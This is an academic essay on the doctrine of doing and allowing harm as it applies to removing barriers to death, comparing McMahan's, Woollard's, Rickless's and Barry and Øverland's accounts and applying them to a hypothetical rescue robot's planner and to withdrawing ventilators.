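The switch, the water and the drowning are the same in versions B and C, so it isn't obvious why a program should need to know whose pump the robot switches off. Philosophers who think ownership matters rely mainly on a few stories in which somebody removes something that is protecting a person from death.

- *Burning Building (enemy)*: a person trapped at the top of a burning building jumps. A firefighter sets up a self-standing net below him and runs off to help elsewhere. The jumper's enemy pulls the net away, and he hits the ground.
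- *Burning Building (firefighter)*: the firefighter moves the net herself, because she needs it to catch two people at another building.
- *Impoverished Village*: this is Bennett's story of the phone call that stops my accountant from sending a tenth of my income to a village, where people die without it.
- *Hospital*: a doctor has just connected a patient to a respirator. Five more patients arrive, who will die unless they can use it. She unplugs the first patient to save the five, and he dies.
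- *Gallows*: an innocent man is standing on a trapdoor with a noose round his neck. Someone pulls the lever, the man falls and the noose kills him.

In all five stories, the agent acts but does nothing to the victim's body. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy nevertheless describes Impoverished Village and Hospital as seemingly clear cases of allowing harm, and the enemy's act and Gallows as seemingly clear cases of doing harm. McMahan, who devised the Burning Building cases, thinks the firefighter merely allows the jumper's death.

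Some philosophers count every removal of a barrier as doing harm, and others count every removal as allowing harm. A third group counts some removals as doing harm and others as allowing it, and a fourth puts removals in a separate category.

### If every removal is a doing

Quinn and Bennett need no special rule for barriers. Taking a net away is an action, so on Quinn's account the firefighter does harm. She also does harm on Bennett's account, because few of the movements she could have made would have taken the net away. This view is the easiest to program, because the program only has to check that the agent acted and that the death depended on the action.

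Hospital and Impoverished Village are hard to classify. Bennett looked for a measure that would put the phone call on the same side as simply not giving, but found none that satisfied him. In *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid*, Persson and Savulescu (2005) try to explain why we hesitate. They suspect that people call some withdrawals "letting die" because they think those withdrawals permissible. Many people make the opposite mistake when they say that a mother who doesn't feed her baby kills the baby, probably because her conduct seems as bad as killing. McMahan himself explains that judgement this way, so Persson and Savulescu accuse him of making a mistake he had warned against.

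Persson and Savulescu discuss the legal case of Tony Bland, who was in a persistent vegetative state when Britain's Law Lords authorised doctors to remove his feeding tube. The judges considered this letting him die. Persson and Savulescu reply that not replacing an empty bag of nutrition would have been letting him die, whereas removing the tube made a change that led to his death. They describe the person who removes such a tube as causing the underlying condition to kill the patient, not as killing him.

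This view is easier to hold if one rejects the doctrine of doing and allowing. Persson and Savulescu reject it, so they can call the doctor in Hospital a doer and still say that she may unplug the patient. But if unplugging the patient is a doing in the same sense as pushing a boulder onto Charlie, a defender of the doctrine such as Quinn has to explain why the doctor's act seems so much easier to justify.

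### If every removal is an allowing

Foot counted enabling as a way of allowing harm, and readers usually take her to have meant that removing a barrier is always enabling. Rickless defends that view in a 2011 article, so he has to explain away our judgements about the enemy and about Gallows.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks the enemy's malice distorts our judgement, and that without the malice the act should look no worse than allowing harm. His example is a passer-by who moves the net from beneath one person to save five. In his view, the passer-by merely allows the one to die, just as the firefighter does.

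Woollard's survey, *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, compares two cases in which the agent has the same motive. His wife, Violet, is trapped at the top of a burning building, and he can save her only by taking a net that is now protecting someone else. The net is his own in one case and belongs to the person it is protecting in the other. Everyone involved is a private citizen. Woollard judges that he permissibly allows the other person's death if he takes his own net, but impermissibly does harm if he takes theirs.

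Rickless could reply that an agent who takes somebody else's net still only allows harm, and that taking the net is wrong because it is theft. But theft is usually easy to excuse when a life is at stake. If the net were lying unused in its owner's garden, the agent could surely borrow it to save Violet. So Rickless would have to say that an excusable theft and a permissible allowing are forbidden in combination. That is possible, since Kagan has argued that the moral factors in a case need not combine by simple addition. But it is simpler to say that the agent does harm.

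Rickless accepts that pulling the lever in Gallows is a doing, but denies that it removes a barrier to an existing threat. In his view, no harmful sequence was under way before the agent pulled the lever, so the agent initiated one.

This seems right, but it is hard to reconcile with Rickless's treatment of Freeze, where he counted the neighbour's vulnerability to cold as part of an existing threat although the neighbour was still warm. The man on the trapdoor is likewise vulnerable to gravity, and the noose is already round his neck. Rickless could reply that the weather was getting worse by itself, whereas nothing on the gallows would change until someone pulled the lever. His view therefore needs to distinguish approaching dangers from those that are merely present.

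### McMahan's three questions

McMahan thinks that our judgements about the enemy and the firefighter are both correct, and looks for what separates them. On his rule, removing a barrier is merely allowing harm if and only if the agent who removes it also provided it and the barrier is either not self-sustaining or not yet working. We can write this as a procedure:

```
1. Did this agent provide the barrier, or act for whoever did?
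       no:   doing
       yes:  go to 2
2. Does the barrier sustain itself?
       no:   allowing
       yes:  go to 3
3. Is the barrier already working against the harm?
       no:   allowing
       yes:  doing
```

The questions are based on the idea that a victim who still depends on an agent's help isn't yet safe. If the agent stops helping, the victim loses something the agent was still giving him. Once the help is complete and needs nothing more from the agent, we think of the victim as safe, and removing the barrier puts him in danger again.

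The answer to the first question is no for the enemy, because he didn't provide the net. The firefighter did provide her net, which stands by itself but hasn't caught anyone yet, so she allows the death. In Impoverished Village, the aid is my own money and hasn't reached anyone, so I allow the deaths.

How to classify Hospital depends on the second question. Persson and Savulescu report that, for McMahan, aid is self-sustaining only if it needs no further action and doesn't use resources that properly belong to the provider. A respirator can run for hours without anyone touching it, but it isn't self-sustaining if it keeps drawing on the hospital's resources and the hospital could be using it for someone else. A doctor who unplugs such a machine therefore allows the patient to die. McMahan contrasts this doctor with an enemy who sneaks into the hospital and turns off the machine. The enemy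 does harm because he didn't provide it.

This makes the second question harder to answer than it looks. A program could use a sensor to check whether a machine needs further input from the agent, but not to find out whose resources the machine is using or whether they could do some good elsewhere.

### Woollard's question about ownership

On Woollard's overall account, the absence of a barrier normally doesn't count as part of a sequence leading to harm. Her rule for barriers lists the exceptions.

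In 2008, Woollard suggested that the absence of a barrier can be part of the harmful sequence if the barrier is in use to prevent or delay that sequence and doesn't consist of the agent's own resources. Removing such a barrier interferes with other people's plans. Her example was a safety net that somebody has provided to catch falling acrobats. On this reading, Foot can count some removals as doing harm. If the victim's own barrier would have stopped the sequence without any contribution from the agent, whoever removes it sustains the sequence, which Foot counted as doing harm.

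The rule in Woollard's 2015 book, as Blair describes it, depends on the victim's relation to the barrier instead of the agent's. The absence of a barrier counts as part of the sequence in either of two situations. One is that the barrier belongs to the victim, or to a third party who has legitimately authorised its use to protect the victim. The other is that the victim has a claim to it that isn't based on need, as he might if he had hired it. Blair's summary gives no separate condition about use, but his example is a rock that the victim owns and has positioned to stop his car. Woollard (2019), in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*, also describes a barrier of this kind as property that was being used to protect its owner. So the later rule can be written with both questions:

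```
1. Whose barrier is it?
       the victim's, or a third party's who has authorised it
       to protect the victim, or one to which the victim has
       a claim not based on need:   go to 2
       anything else:               allowing
2. Is it in use against this harmful sequence?
       yes:  doing
       no:   allowing
```

The two versions give different results when nobody has authorised the protection. Suppose Victor hides from a rolling boulder behind a stranger's parked car, whose owner knows nothing about it. Bob drives the car away, and the boulder kills Victor. Under the 2008 version, Bob does harm, because the car isn't his and Victor is using it. Under the 2015 version, Bob allows Victor's death, because Victor's only claim to the car is that he needs it.

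| Case | McMahan | Woollard, 2008 | Woollard, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burning Building (enemy) | doing: he didn't provide the net | doing: the net isn't his and is in use | doing: the fire brigade put it there for the jumper |
| Burning Building (firefighter) | allowing: she provided it and it isn't yet working | allowing: she is using her brigade's own net | allowing: the brigade has withdrawn its protection |
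| Impoverished Village | allowing: I was the provider and no money has arrived | allowing: the money is mine | allowing: the village's claim is based on need |
| Hospital | allowing: the machine uses the hospital's resources | allowing: the machine is the hospital's | allowing, unless the patient has a claim beyond need |
| Gallows, someone else's trapdoor | doing: the agent didn't provide it | doing, if a closed trapdoor counts as in use | depends on the man's claim to it |
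| Gallows, the agent's own trapdoor | allowing | allowing | depends on the man's claim to it |

The rules agree on the first four rows, but they can disagree when the barrier changes owner. Suppose a passer-by buys a net, gives it to the person at the window as a present, and takes it away before he jumps. Read literally, McMahan's rule implies that she allows his death, because she provided the net and it wasn't yet working. On Woollard's rule she does harm, because the net was his. It is hard to believe that giving him the net made no difference, so this case favours Woollard.

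Suppose a hiker finds a boulder that belongs to nobody and rolls it into a gap in a river bank, where it holds back a flood from a village. A day later she rolls it out again, and people drown. She provided the barrier, but it was already working and needed nothing more from her, so on McMahan's rule she does harm. On Woollard's 2015 rule she allows harm, since the boulder isn't the villagers' and they have no obvious claim to it apart from need. McMahan's answer seems more natural here, as does Woollard's 2008 answer.

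### Whose trapdoor, and on whose behalf

Gallows is a more serious problem for McMahan, because it needs no unusual arrangement of gifts. If the person who pulls the lever owns the trapdoor, his property holds the man up. The barrier may therefore not count as self-sustaining, and the rule would then class the hanging as allowing a death, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

McMahan's earlier statement of the rule also required that the agent not be causally responsible for the victim's need for aid. This condition might have helped, because a hangman who put the noose round the man's neck is responsible for his need of a floor. But as Persson and Savulescu explain, McMahan later treated the condition as unnecessary. Suppose you infect someone with a deadly disease, keep him alive by connecting him to your own body and then disconnect yourself. McMahan thinks that you may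 have killed him by infecting him, but that disconnecting yourself only lets him die. If we treated Gallows the same way, putting on the noose would be killing and pulling the lever would be allowing death. The condition would also not help if somebody else had put the man on the gallows and the owner of the trapdoor merely pulled the lever.

Woollard's 2008 rule has the same difficulty with the agent's own trapdoor, and another with guns. She used the sear, the catch inside a gun, as an example of a barrier in use, but the sear in a murderer's own gun is one of his resources. Her 2015 rule allows for a claim that isn't based on need, so we might say that the man on the gallows has a claim to the trapdoor's staying shut. But this looks like his right not to be hanged under another description. If such claims count, we must decide what people may do to him before we can use the rule to classify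 opening the trapdoor as doing or allowing harm. Woollard could instead say that people take it for granted that floors will stay in place, but this is doubtful of the trapdoor on a gallows.

Both rules would improve if they first asked, following Rickless's point about Gallows, whether the harm was already on its way to the victim or whether removing the barrier started it. If the removal started it, the agent does harm, whoever owns the trapdoor or the gun. Ownership would then matter only when the barrier held back a harm already on its way. But someone would have to define when a harm counts as being on its way, and Rickless had trouble with that distinction in Freeze.

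Agents also often act for one another, which complicates the classification. If a second firefighter moves the net to save more people, it doesn't seem to matter that the first one put it there. McMahan allows for this by letting one agent act on another's behalf, or several act as a team. If one person's body is keeping a patient alive, and a doctor disconnects the patient at that person's request, the doctor too can be letting the patient die. Woollard's rule needs a similar allowance, since the net belongs to the fire brigade, not the firefighter.

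Rickless's passer-by is harder to classify. He has nothing to do with the fire brigade, but moves its net from one person to five. If only authorised people count as acting for the provider, he does harm on both rules, although he makes the same movements as the firefighter for the same reason. We could say that he acts on the provider's behalf because he does what she would have wanted. But then an enemy could claim the same whenever the provider would have approved, and it would no longer be clear what acting on someone's behalf requires. A reader who thinks that the passer-by and the firefighter must be classified the same way has a reason to prefer one of the uniform views.

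### Persson and Savulescu against McMahan

McMahan wanted a distinction that contained no moral verdict. Persson and Savulescu share that aim but argue that he did not achieve it. McMahan's second question depends on which resources properly belong to the provider. They take these to be resources that the provider may permissibly use, and so conclude that his rule counts a withdrawal as letting die because the withdrawal is permissible.

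Owning a barrier doesn't guarantee that an agent may remove it. Suppose an agent pulls his own net from under a falling person only because he doesn't want the heat to damage its expensive frame. This is plainly wrong. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* reports that many people would call it murder, while Woollard herself counts it as an active kind of allowing. So her rule and McMahan's don't count a withdrawal as an allowing just because it is permissible. They do depend on a narrower moral fact, about what belongs to whom. Woollard accepts this dependence openly, but it is awkward for McMahan, who hoped to avoid it.

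Persson and Savulescu also appeal to the meaning of "letting". On their definition, you let something be the case only if it will be the case unless someone makes a change, and you decide not to make one although you know that you could. If the doctor leaves the respirator on, she lets the patient live. If switching it off were letting him die, she would be letting something happen whatever she did. They reject this because letting a thing happen must have an alternative, which is to cause a change that prevents it.

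Persson and Savulescu press the point with a case they call *Allergy*. A machine gives a dying patient a drug that will prolong his life unless he has an allergic reaction. He has one, and it will kill him unless we remove the machine at once. If we remove it, his original disease will kill him just as soon. They say McMahan has to hold that we let the patient die whichever we choose. McMahan might accept this, since we can't save the patient. But it does show that his notion of letting differs from theirs, on which someone who lets a thing happen leaves the world as it was.

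In one of their cases, you are sheltering from a blizzard beside a fire that you have to keep feeding with wood. If you stay inside and stop feeding the fire, you let yourself die of cold, but if you walk out into the snow, you cause your own death. Few people think it worse to kill oneself than to let oneself die, so moral judgement is unlikely to be distorting these descriptions. Yet McMahan's rule seems to classify both as letting die, because you provided the warmth and it needed more wood from you. A defender of the rule could answer that walking out moves the victim into the danger, while the firefighter and the doctor leave the victim where he is. A closer comparison would be putting out the fire and staying beside it, and it is much less clear whether that is killing or letting die.

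They add an example in which a man takes fish he has bred out of his own aquarium. On McMahan's analysis, he lets them die, because he provided the water, but he would kill fish that he took out of the sea. If one sea fish had slipped into the aquarium and he emptied it, he would kill that fish and let all the others die. McMahan acknowledges the implication about the aquarium. The question that helped with Gallows would help here too, since nothing was about to suffocate the fish before he took them out.

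In another case, *Shock*, a patient's body has adapted so thoroughly to a drug that stopping it will kill him by a kind of shock, not by the disease the drug was meant to hold back. Persson and Savulescu say that stopping the drug is clearly killing, because it produces a new cause of death. Any rule for barriers therefore applies only when the victim dies of the thing the barrier was keeping out, and a program has to check this before checking whose barrier it was.

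In *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, McMahan (1993) described his aims as partly constructive and partly sceptical. He thought a clearer account of killing and letting die would protect the distinction from the objection that it doesn't match ordinary judgements. He also suggested that those judgements may seem less well grounded than we would like once we see where they come from.

### If removals are a class of their own

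Other philosophers think it is a mistake to look for a dividing line, because removing a barrier is neither doing harm nor merely allowing it. They disagree about how hard it is to justify removing one.

Matthew Hanser (1999) calls the class *preventing people from being saved*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks it is morally equivalent to allowing harm, other things being equal, but worse if the resources the victim needs don't belong to the agent. His moral conclusions are therefore like McMahan's, but he uses ownership to decide how bad the conduct is, whereas McMahan uses it to decide whether the conduct is an allowing.

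Timothy Hall (2008) calls these cases *denials of resources* and gives them no fixed place between doing and allowing harm. He argues that earlier accounts haven't shown that denying someone a resource has anything important in common with failing to act. He also argues that the moral status of a denial depends largely on who has a right to the resource, unlike that of pushing someone under water or failing to pull him out. He thinks the constraint against doing harm and the permission to allow it come from personal rights that people have independently of any political arrangement, while the rules about denying resources don't.

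Hanser's and Hall's views are attractive to a programmer because classification needs no label for ownership. The program puts every removal of a barrier in the same class and looks up who owns the barrier only when it decides whether the agent may remove it. Persson and Savulescu's complaint about hidden moral premises would then not apply, because the moral fact is used where one expects it, in deciding what is permitted.

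Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland, in their book on global poverty (2016), call the class *enabling harm*. They ask whether the agent was relevant to the harm through something she did, and whether a complete causal process links what she did to the harm. If both answers are yes, she does harm. If both are no, she allows it. If she acted but no complete process links her action to the harm, she enables it. Kick is therefore an enabling, and so is the enemy's removal of the net. Barry, Lindauer and Øverland, in *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, add a case in which the agent creates an obstacle. A cart is rolling towards Tom, who could get out of its way, but John puts a rock on the ground that stops Tom, and the cart injures him. They count this as enabling as well. (They also offer survey evidence that ordinary people treat enabling as a separate class.)

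A complete process usually involves a transfer of energy and momentum, but it can also involve a release of stored energy. In one of Barry and Øverland's cases, which Woollard discusses, a rock under the wheel holds a cart at the top of a hill. Sue removes the rock, and the cart rolls down and injures Bill. Barry and Øverland count her as doing harm because the cart's stored energy carries the process from her action to his injury. By the same reasoning, opening a trapdoor under a standing man releases his stored energy, so Gallows is a doing. So is firing an ordinary gun, because the trigger releases a loaded spring. Classifying these cases as doings is an advantage over both barrier rules, although the classification again depends on whether the dangerous thing was already moving.

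| Account | Name of the class | How hard it is to justify |
|---|---|---|
| Hanser | preventing people from being saved | as hard as allowing harm, other things being equal; harder if the needed resources aren't the agent's |
| Hall | denials of resources | depends largely on who has a right to the resource |
| Barry and Øverland | enabling harm | harder than allowing harm and easier than doing it |

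Barry and Øverland measure this difficulty by how much an agent must bear to avoid the harm, which is more for doing harm than for enabling it, and more for enabling it than for merely allowing it. Barry and colleagues add that reasons against enabling seem weaker than reasons against doing when the question is whether to shift a harm from some people to others, as the doctor does in Hospital, but stronger than reasons against allowing when the agent would be shifting the harm from herself to someone else. *Are Enabling and Allowing Harm Morally Equivalent?* (2015) also argues that enabling is harder to justify than allowing, using cases of self-defence and cases in which people act on a reasonable belief that an obstacle to harm will stay in place. Hanser's starting point doesn't obviously capture the difference such a belief makes, since a climber may have set out only because the net was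 there.

Barry and Øverland explain the extra weight with the idea of *giving rise to cost*. In *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability*, Barry (2019) says that a person gives rise to cost if somebody would have avoided a serious loss had that person not been there. The victim can then complain that he would have been fine without that person around. Barry treats enabling as a way of contributing to harm, not as a way of failing to prevent it. A country that sells arms to a dictator, who uses them to terrorise his people, contributes to their suffering by providing the means.

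This explanation works well for the enemy at the burning building, because without him the net would have been in place. It doesn't fit the firefighter, because without her there would have been no net and the jumper would have died anyway. The same is true of the doctor in Hospital if nobody else would have connected the patient to the machine. If we remove the firefighter and the doctor from the whole story, they give rise to no cost, and nothing seems to make their conduct worse than allowing harm, but they do give rise to cost if we remove them only from the moment they withdraw the aid. So the account has to specify when the comparison begins, as the tests with a passive baseline did. Choosing the whole story would bring in something close to McMahan's question about who provided the barrier.

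Woollard agrees that it matters whether the agent acted and whether an intact sequence links the action to the harm, but she thinks both conditions need a fuller description. The condition about action comes from Judith Jarvis Thomson, who suggested that doings have a "how" and allowings don't. Woollard replies that failures to act can have one too. When she fails to collect her children on time, her husband always asks how it happened, and the answer may be a broken-down car or a puppy. Barry and Øverland avoid this problem by asking how the agent was relevant to the harm, but they then need a way to identify the relevant fact and tell whether it is about doing something.

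She also asks what transferring energy and releasing it have in common, and whether anything else could complete a process. Pronouncing a couple married, donating online and enacting a law can all be links in an intact sequence, although energy has little to do with it. Barry and Øverland say they don't want to extend their analysis to such cases.

Woollard's most important objection is that the physical test treats two different kinds of removal alike. A boulder is rolling towards Victor, who is trapped on a slope, and a parked car will stop it. Bob drives the car away, and the boulder kills Victor. If the car is Victor's, Woollard thinks its absence is part of the sequence leading to his death, so Bob does harm. If the car is Bob's, she thinks he enables the harm, which she counts as a way of allowing it. In her snakebite example, Bob will die unless he drives to hospital, and she thinks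 he may take his own car but not Victor's.

Barry and Øverland could accept these judgements by adopting Hanser's view that taking away a barrier is worse if it isn't the agent's. Woollard anticipates this and argues that it gets the explanation backwards. In her view, Bob has to sacrifice more to leave Victor's car alone because driving it away would be harming Victor. She says the disagreement is partly about how to use the word "allow", since she too thinks that allowing harm by acting is harder to justify than allowing it by doing nothing.

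Barry and Øverland also disagree with Woollard about particular cases. Suppose a rock is protecting an innocent person from a runaway cart, and an agent could move it to protect his own limb from a second cart. Barry and Øverland think it is plainly impermissible for him to move the rock if the other person will die, but Woollard doesn't find this obvious.

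## Judging an agent that stops giving aid

The robot at the pump removed protection it had provided to the worker. McMahan's and Woollard's barrier rules depend on who provided a barrier and who owns it, but an ordinary planning model includes neither fact.

### Writing aid into a plan

Aid usually has to last. The worker lives only if a pump is working at every step from the arrival of the water until the arrival of the crew. The robot's plan therefore has a condition to maintain, and it fails if the condition is false at any step in that period. We can attach a record to the condition:

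```
condition:  a working pump at every step while water is coming in
protects:   the worker, against drowning in this flood
provider:   the agent who put the protection in place
owner:      whose resources the protection uses
upkeep:     whether the provider must keep acting for it to last
working:    whether it is already holding the harm back
```

The robot is the provider in all four versions of the pump case. The owner is the worker in version C and the robot in the others. Only the pump in version A needs upkeep, and only the pump in version D isn't working yet.

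A program can fill in most of this record itself. The log of past actions shows which agent made the condition true. To find out whether the aid needs upkeep, the program can simulate the robot with its motors off and check whether the condition persists. The motors are off because, if doing nothing included carrying on with a routine, pumping by hand would seem to need no upkeep. The aid is already working if the harm would start to reach the victim as soon as the aid stopped. A person has to enter the owner, because the program can't find that by simulation.

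A provider can also give something up by continuing aid that needs no upkeep. Chakraborty and colleagues' model allows only the alternatives an agent could have carried out. It gives every agent a store of resources and counts the resources each action uses against the agent who performs it. Some resources run out, such as time, money and effort. Others, such as a lock, are exclusive, so two actions can't use them at once. In version A, each step of pumping would use some of the robot's effort. In version B, the pump is an exclusive resource, because the robot can't drain another shaft with it while it stands in this one. The model can therefore represent whether the robot gives anything up by leaving the pump running. Because the model lets an agent set each variable only once, the modeller needs a separate variable for the pump at each step.

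The model also has gates, which are conditions that determine whether an action is open to an agent. Chakraborty and colleagues treat rules and contracts as further gates, but ownership should not be represented this way. If a gate stops the robot from switching off somebody else's pump, the robot never has that option in the model, so the model can't classify a case in which the robot does it anyway. The record of the aid should include the owner instead.

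With these labels, the two barrier rules are short:

```
McMahan
  allowing:  the agent is the provider, or acts for the provider,
             and (upkeep = yes, or owner = provider, or working = no)
  doing:     otherwise

Woollard (2015)
  doing:     the protection is in use against this harm, and
             (it belongs to the victim,
              or to a third party who authorised its use for the victim,
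              or the victim has a claim to it not based on need)
  allowing:  otherwise
```

The owner entry has to name the owner of what the agent takes away, which may be only part of what protects the victim. Suppose the robot stops working a pump that belongs to the worker. It leaves the pump in place and withdraws only its labour. On Woollard's account the relevant fact is that the robot isn't pumping, so it allows the death. A program that looks up the owner of the pump will instead classify this as doing harm.

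### The verdicts side by side

| Test | A: stops pumping | B: switches off its own pump | C: switches off the worker's pump | D: removes its pump before the water comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive baseline, robot inert from the moment of withdrawal | allowing | doing | doing | doing |
| Counting test, over single actions | allowing | doing | doing | doing |
| Foot | allowing | allowing | allowing | allowing |
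| McMahan, if using the provider's own equipment is enough to keep aid from being self-sustaining | allowing | allowing | doing | allowing |
| McMahan, if only upkeep matters | allowing | doing | doing | allowing |
| Woollard | allowing | allowing | doing | allowing |

Every test classifies version A as allowing harm. The classification of version B depends on the exact wording of McMahan's rule. As Persson and Savulescu report it, aid isn't self-sustaining if it needs upkeep or uses the provider's own resources. The pump is the robot's, so switching it off merely allows the death. A program that checked only for upkeep would instead classify this as doing harm, because the pump runs without help. On Persson and Savulescu's reading, McMahan and Woollard agree about all four versions.

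Persson and Savulescu also quote an earlier remark of McMahan's about a machine that draws continuously on the provider's resources and "exacts opportunity costs". If removing aid counts as allowing harm only when there are such costs, the verdict on version B depends on the robot's other work. A robot that takes the pump away allows the death if it has a second shaft to drain, but does harm if it has no other use for the pump. It would be strange if a robot could turn a killing into a letting die by taking on another task, which is a reason to prefer the reading on which ownership is enough. On that reading, whether a barrier has started working matters only if the provider has given it away or never owned it, as with the hiker's boulder in the river bank.

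Version D divides Bennett from McMahan on either reading, because only McMahan's rule depends on whether the pump has begun to work.

We need a fifth version to separate McMahan's rule from Woollard's, in which the robot gives the worker a pump and takes it back while the shaft is dry. As with the net that a passer-by gives away and takes back, this is allowing harm under McMahan's rule and doing harm under Woollard's, and Woollard's answer again seems better. The table gives the usual reading of Foot. Under Woollard's reinterpretation of Foot in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, version C would be doing harm, and Foot's row would match Woollard's.

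Kamm's account explains why these labels might matter even to someone who disagrees about the word "allow". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kamm holds that letting die has two essential properties that can make it more acceptable than killing. The victim loses only life that he would have had with the agent's help at that time, and the alternative is for the agent to be interfered with. Kamm thinks some killings also have both properties and are then morally equivalent to letting die. So a philosopher could agree with Bennett that the robot does harm in version B and still judge it as if it had let the worker die. This argument is much weaker in version C, because the pump is the worker's and the robot only has to leave it alone.

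Kamm's first property also suggests that the record should include whether the aid displaced other help. Suppose a second robot was bringing its own pump but turned back when it saw the first pump running. If the first robot now switches its pump off, the worker loses a life he would have had without that robot. The labels for version B haven't changed, so McMahan and Woollard's rules still give the same verdict. A program could detect the difference by rerunning the whole story without the first robot. That comparison gave poor answers as a general test of doing harm, but here it would show whether the aid had displaced other help.

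### What a planner would do with each test

A planner that knows how its conduct will be classified can use this to choose what kind of aid to give. Suppose that a plan loses 10 points for each death the robot allows and 100 for each death that counts as its own doing. The robot can work its pump by hand, which loses 1 point for effort, or install it to run by itself, which loses none. Before the crew arrives, the robot may be offered another job that requires the pump and is worth 30 points. The table gives the robot's expected score if it takes the job whenever that raises the score.

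| What the robot does at the start | 20% chance of the other job | 50% chance of the other job |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't help | −4 | 5 |
| Works the pump by hand | 3 | 9 |
| Installs the pump, when switching it off counts as doing | 0 | 0 |
| Installs the pump, when switching it off counts as allowing | 4 | 10 |

Under the passive baseline or the counting test, switching off the self-running pump counts as doing harm. The robot would lose 100 points to gain 30, so it would turn the job down. If it pumps by hand, it loses only 10 points by stopping, so it would accept. It therefore prefers to pump by hand, because the smaller penalty leaves it free to take the job. With a 20% chance of another job, this choice raises the worker's chance of drowning from zero to 20%. A planner could get the same advantage by fitting the self-running pump with a timer that stops it unless the robot presses a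 button at every step.

But suppose the robot has only the self-running pump and there is a 50% chance of the other job. If switching off the pump counts as doing harm, helping scores 0 and staying away scores 5, so the robot doesn't help at all. A rule that penalizes withdrawing aid can therefore also discourage an agent from starting it. If switching off counts as allowing harm, the robot installs the better pump, but it then abandons the worker as readily as if it were pumping by hand.

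These incentives affect only jobs worth between 10 and 100 points. Whichever way it was pumping, the robot would turn down a job worth less than 10 points and abandon the worker for a job worth more than 100. A designer could therefore reduce the problem by raising the penalty for an allowed death. But if the other job is rescuing several people from another shaft, we may want the robot to be free to go.

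The rules about barriers create other incentives. Under Woollard's rule, the penalty for taking back a pump is 10 points if the pump still belongs to the robot and 100 if the robot has given it to the worker. A planner would therefore lend pumps and never give them away. Under McMahan's rule, a robot that has given a pump away can take it back for the lower penalty until the water arrives. If it expects another job, it has a reason to take the pump back while the shaft is dry, before it knows whether it will need the pump. On the usual reading of Foot, the lower penalty applies to taking any pump, including one that the worker brought with him, so a planner would treat other people's safety equipment as available for its own use.

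The example includes only the drowning, but a pump will also have effects that nobody can foresee. Mogensen and MacAskill argued in 2021, as Nye had in 2014, that the distinction between doing and allowing harm leads to paralysis. Almost anything we do may cause harm in the distant future, so if harm we do is harder to justify than harm we allow, it seems we should be as passive as possible. Unruh (2023) replies, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that doing harm is harder to justify only when the behaviour increases somebody's risk of harm as judged beforehand. By this standard, installing the pump needs no special justification if it increases nobody's foreseeable risk. Switching it off increases the worker's risk compared with leaving it running, but not compared with the robot never having come.

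### Dangers the agent created

The robot had no part in causing the flood. Suppose instead that it had broken the wall that held the water back, and then stopped pumping by hand. Both the comparison that starts at the moment of withdrawal and the count of actions would still classify this as allowing the drowning. But the robot's earlier conduct would make the drowning something it had done.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with a woman who, one morning, poisons a teapot from which one man drinks every afternoon. He will die unless she warns him. Hanna argued in 2014 that if the poisoner doesn't warn him, she fails to prevent her earlier act from becoming a killing, and so allows herself to have killed, but does not commit a further killing.

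Hanna compares allowing oneself to have killed with ordinary allowing and ordinary doing. Normally, someone who can prevent either one death or five should prevent the five. But if Agent has to choose between warning her victim and saving five strangers from drowning, it seems she must warn her victim. So allowing herself to have killed is worse than merely allowing a death. Now suppose five people are about to drink the poisoned tea, and Agent can reach them in time only by driving down a narrow mountain path blocked by an innocent, unconscious person. It seems impermissible to drive over him. If letting the five die were equivalent to killing them, she would be choosing between killing one person and killing five, and should kill the one. So allowing herself to have killed isn't as bad as killing.

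For a planner, this seems to call for a third weight between the other two. Let *a* be the weight of a death the robot allows, *d* the weight of a death it does, and *m* the weight of a death it allows from a danger it created. If the weights simply add up, Hanna's judgements require

*m* > 5*a* and *d* > 5*m*, and therefore *d* > 25*a*.

No value of *m* works with the weights of 10 and 100 that we gave the pump robot, because *m* would have to be above 50 and below 20. The designer could increase the gap between the weights, treat the ban on killing as a limit that no number of rescues can outweigh, or drop the assumption that the weights can be added together, which Kagan criticised on other grounds.

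Persson thinks that defenders of the doctrine of doing and allowing have no good explanation for a middle weight. They can give special importance to what a person is doing now, which he finds mysterious, or to the line between a person's own agency and everything else. He finds the second option self-indulgent because he sees no reason to care more about the rights one has violated oneself than about equally serious violations by others. Hanna's judgements seem to depend on both ideas, since Agent's past gives her a special reason to warn her victim but matters less than what she does to the person on the path.

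Persson also describes an agent who feels a spasm starting in her finger that will pull a gun's trigger and kill Vic unless she suppresses it. Letting the spasm happen seems to be letting herself kill, and he denies that it can make a moral difference whether a twitch comes from inside or outside her body. Robots could face similar cases if a low-level controller starts a movement that the planner could cancel. If the robot's arm is drifting towards the pump's off switch and the planner does nothing, the counting test classifies this as allowing, since most of the planner's options leave the arm drifting. The result under the passive baseline again depends on whether a passive robot has its motors off or follows its current routine.

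An agent can also create a danger by abandoning a rescue halfway. Suppose the worker was in a dry side tunnel, and the robot started to carry him up the main shaft, then put him down where the water would arrive first. Leaving him there is a failure to help, but he is in danger because of where the robot put him. The record of the aid should therefore include the victim's condition before the aid began. If he is now worse off, the program should examine the carrying as well as the stopping. Unruh argued in 2021 that letting oneself do harm is one of a larger group of cases in which an agent is relevant to a harm in more than one way. She thinks such cases arise often, for example when we decide whether to mitigate climate change caused by our own past emissions.

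### Withholding a ventilator and withdrawing one

Persson and Savulescu describe a patient with advanced leukaemia, for whom aggressive treatment would mean chemotherapy, drugs to support his heart and artificial ventilation. If his doctors never start it and he dies sooner as a result, they uncontroversially let him die. The disagreement is about whether they also let him die if they start the treatment and then withdraw it.

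Bronner (2018), in *Two Ways to Kill a Patient*, calls the position that a doctor who withdraws life-sustaining treatment allows the patient to die, rather than killing him, the Standard View. American Medical Association policy statements quoted in *Killing and letting die* condemned mercy killing but allowed doctors to "cease or omit treatment" so that a terminally ill patient could die. The phrase groups stopping treatment with never starting it.

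The hospital's ventilator has the same labels as the pump in version B. The hospital provides and owns it, it may run without anyone touching it, and it is already working. Foot, McMahan and Woollard therefore support the Standard View in the ordinary case. On the counting test and on Quinn's account, switching it off counts as doing harm, while never connecting it counts as allowing harm. Bronner distinguishes two ways of understanding killing and argues that, on the relevant one, the Standard View escapes the usual criticisms but still faces several problems.

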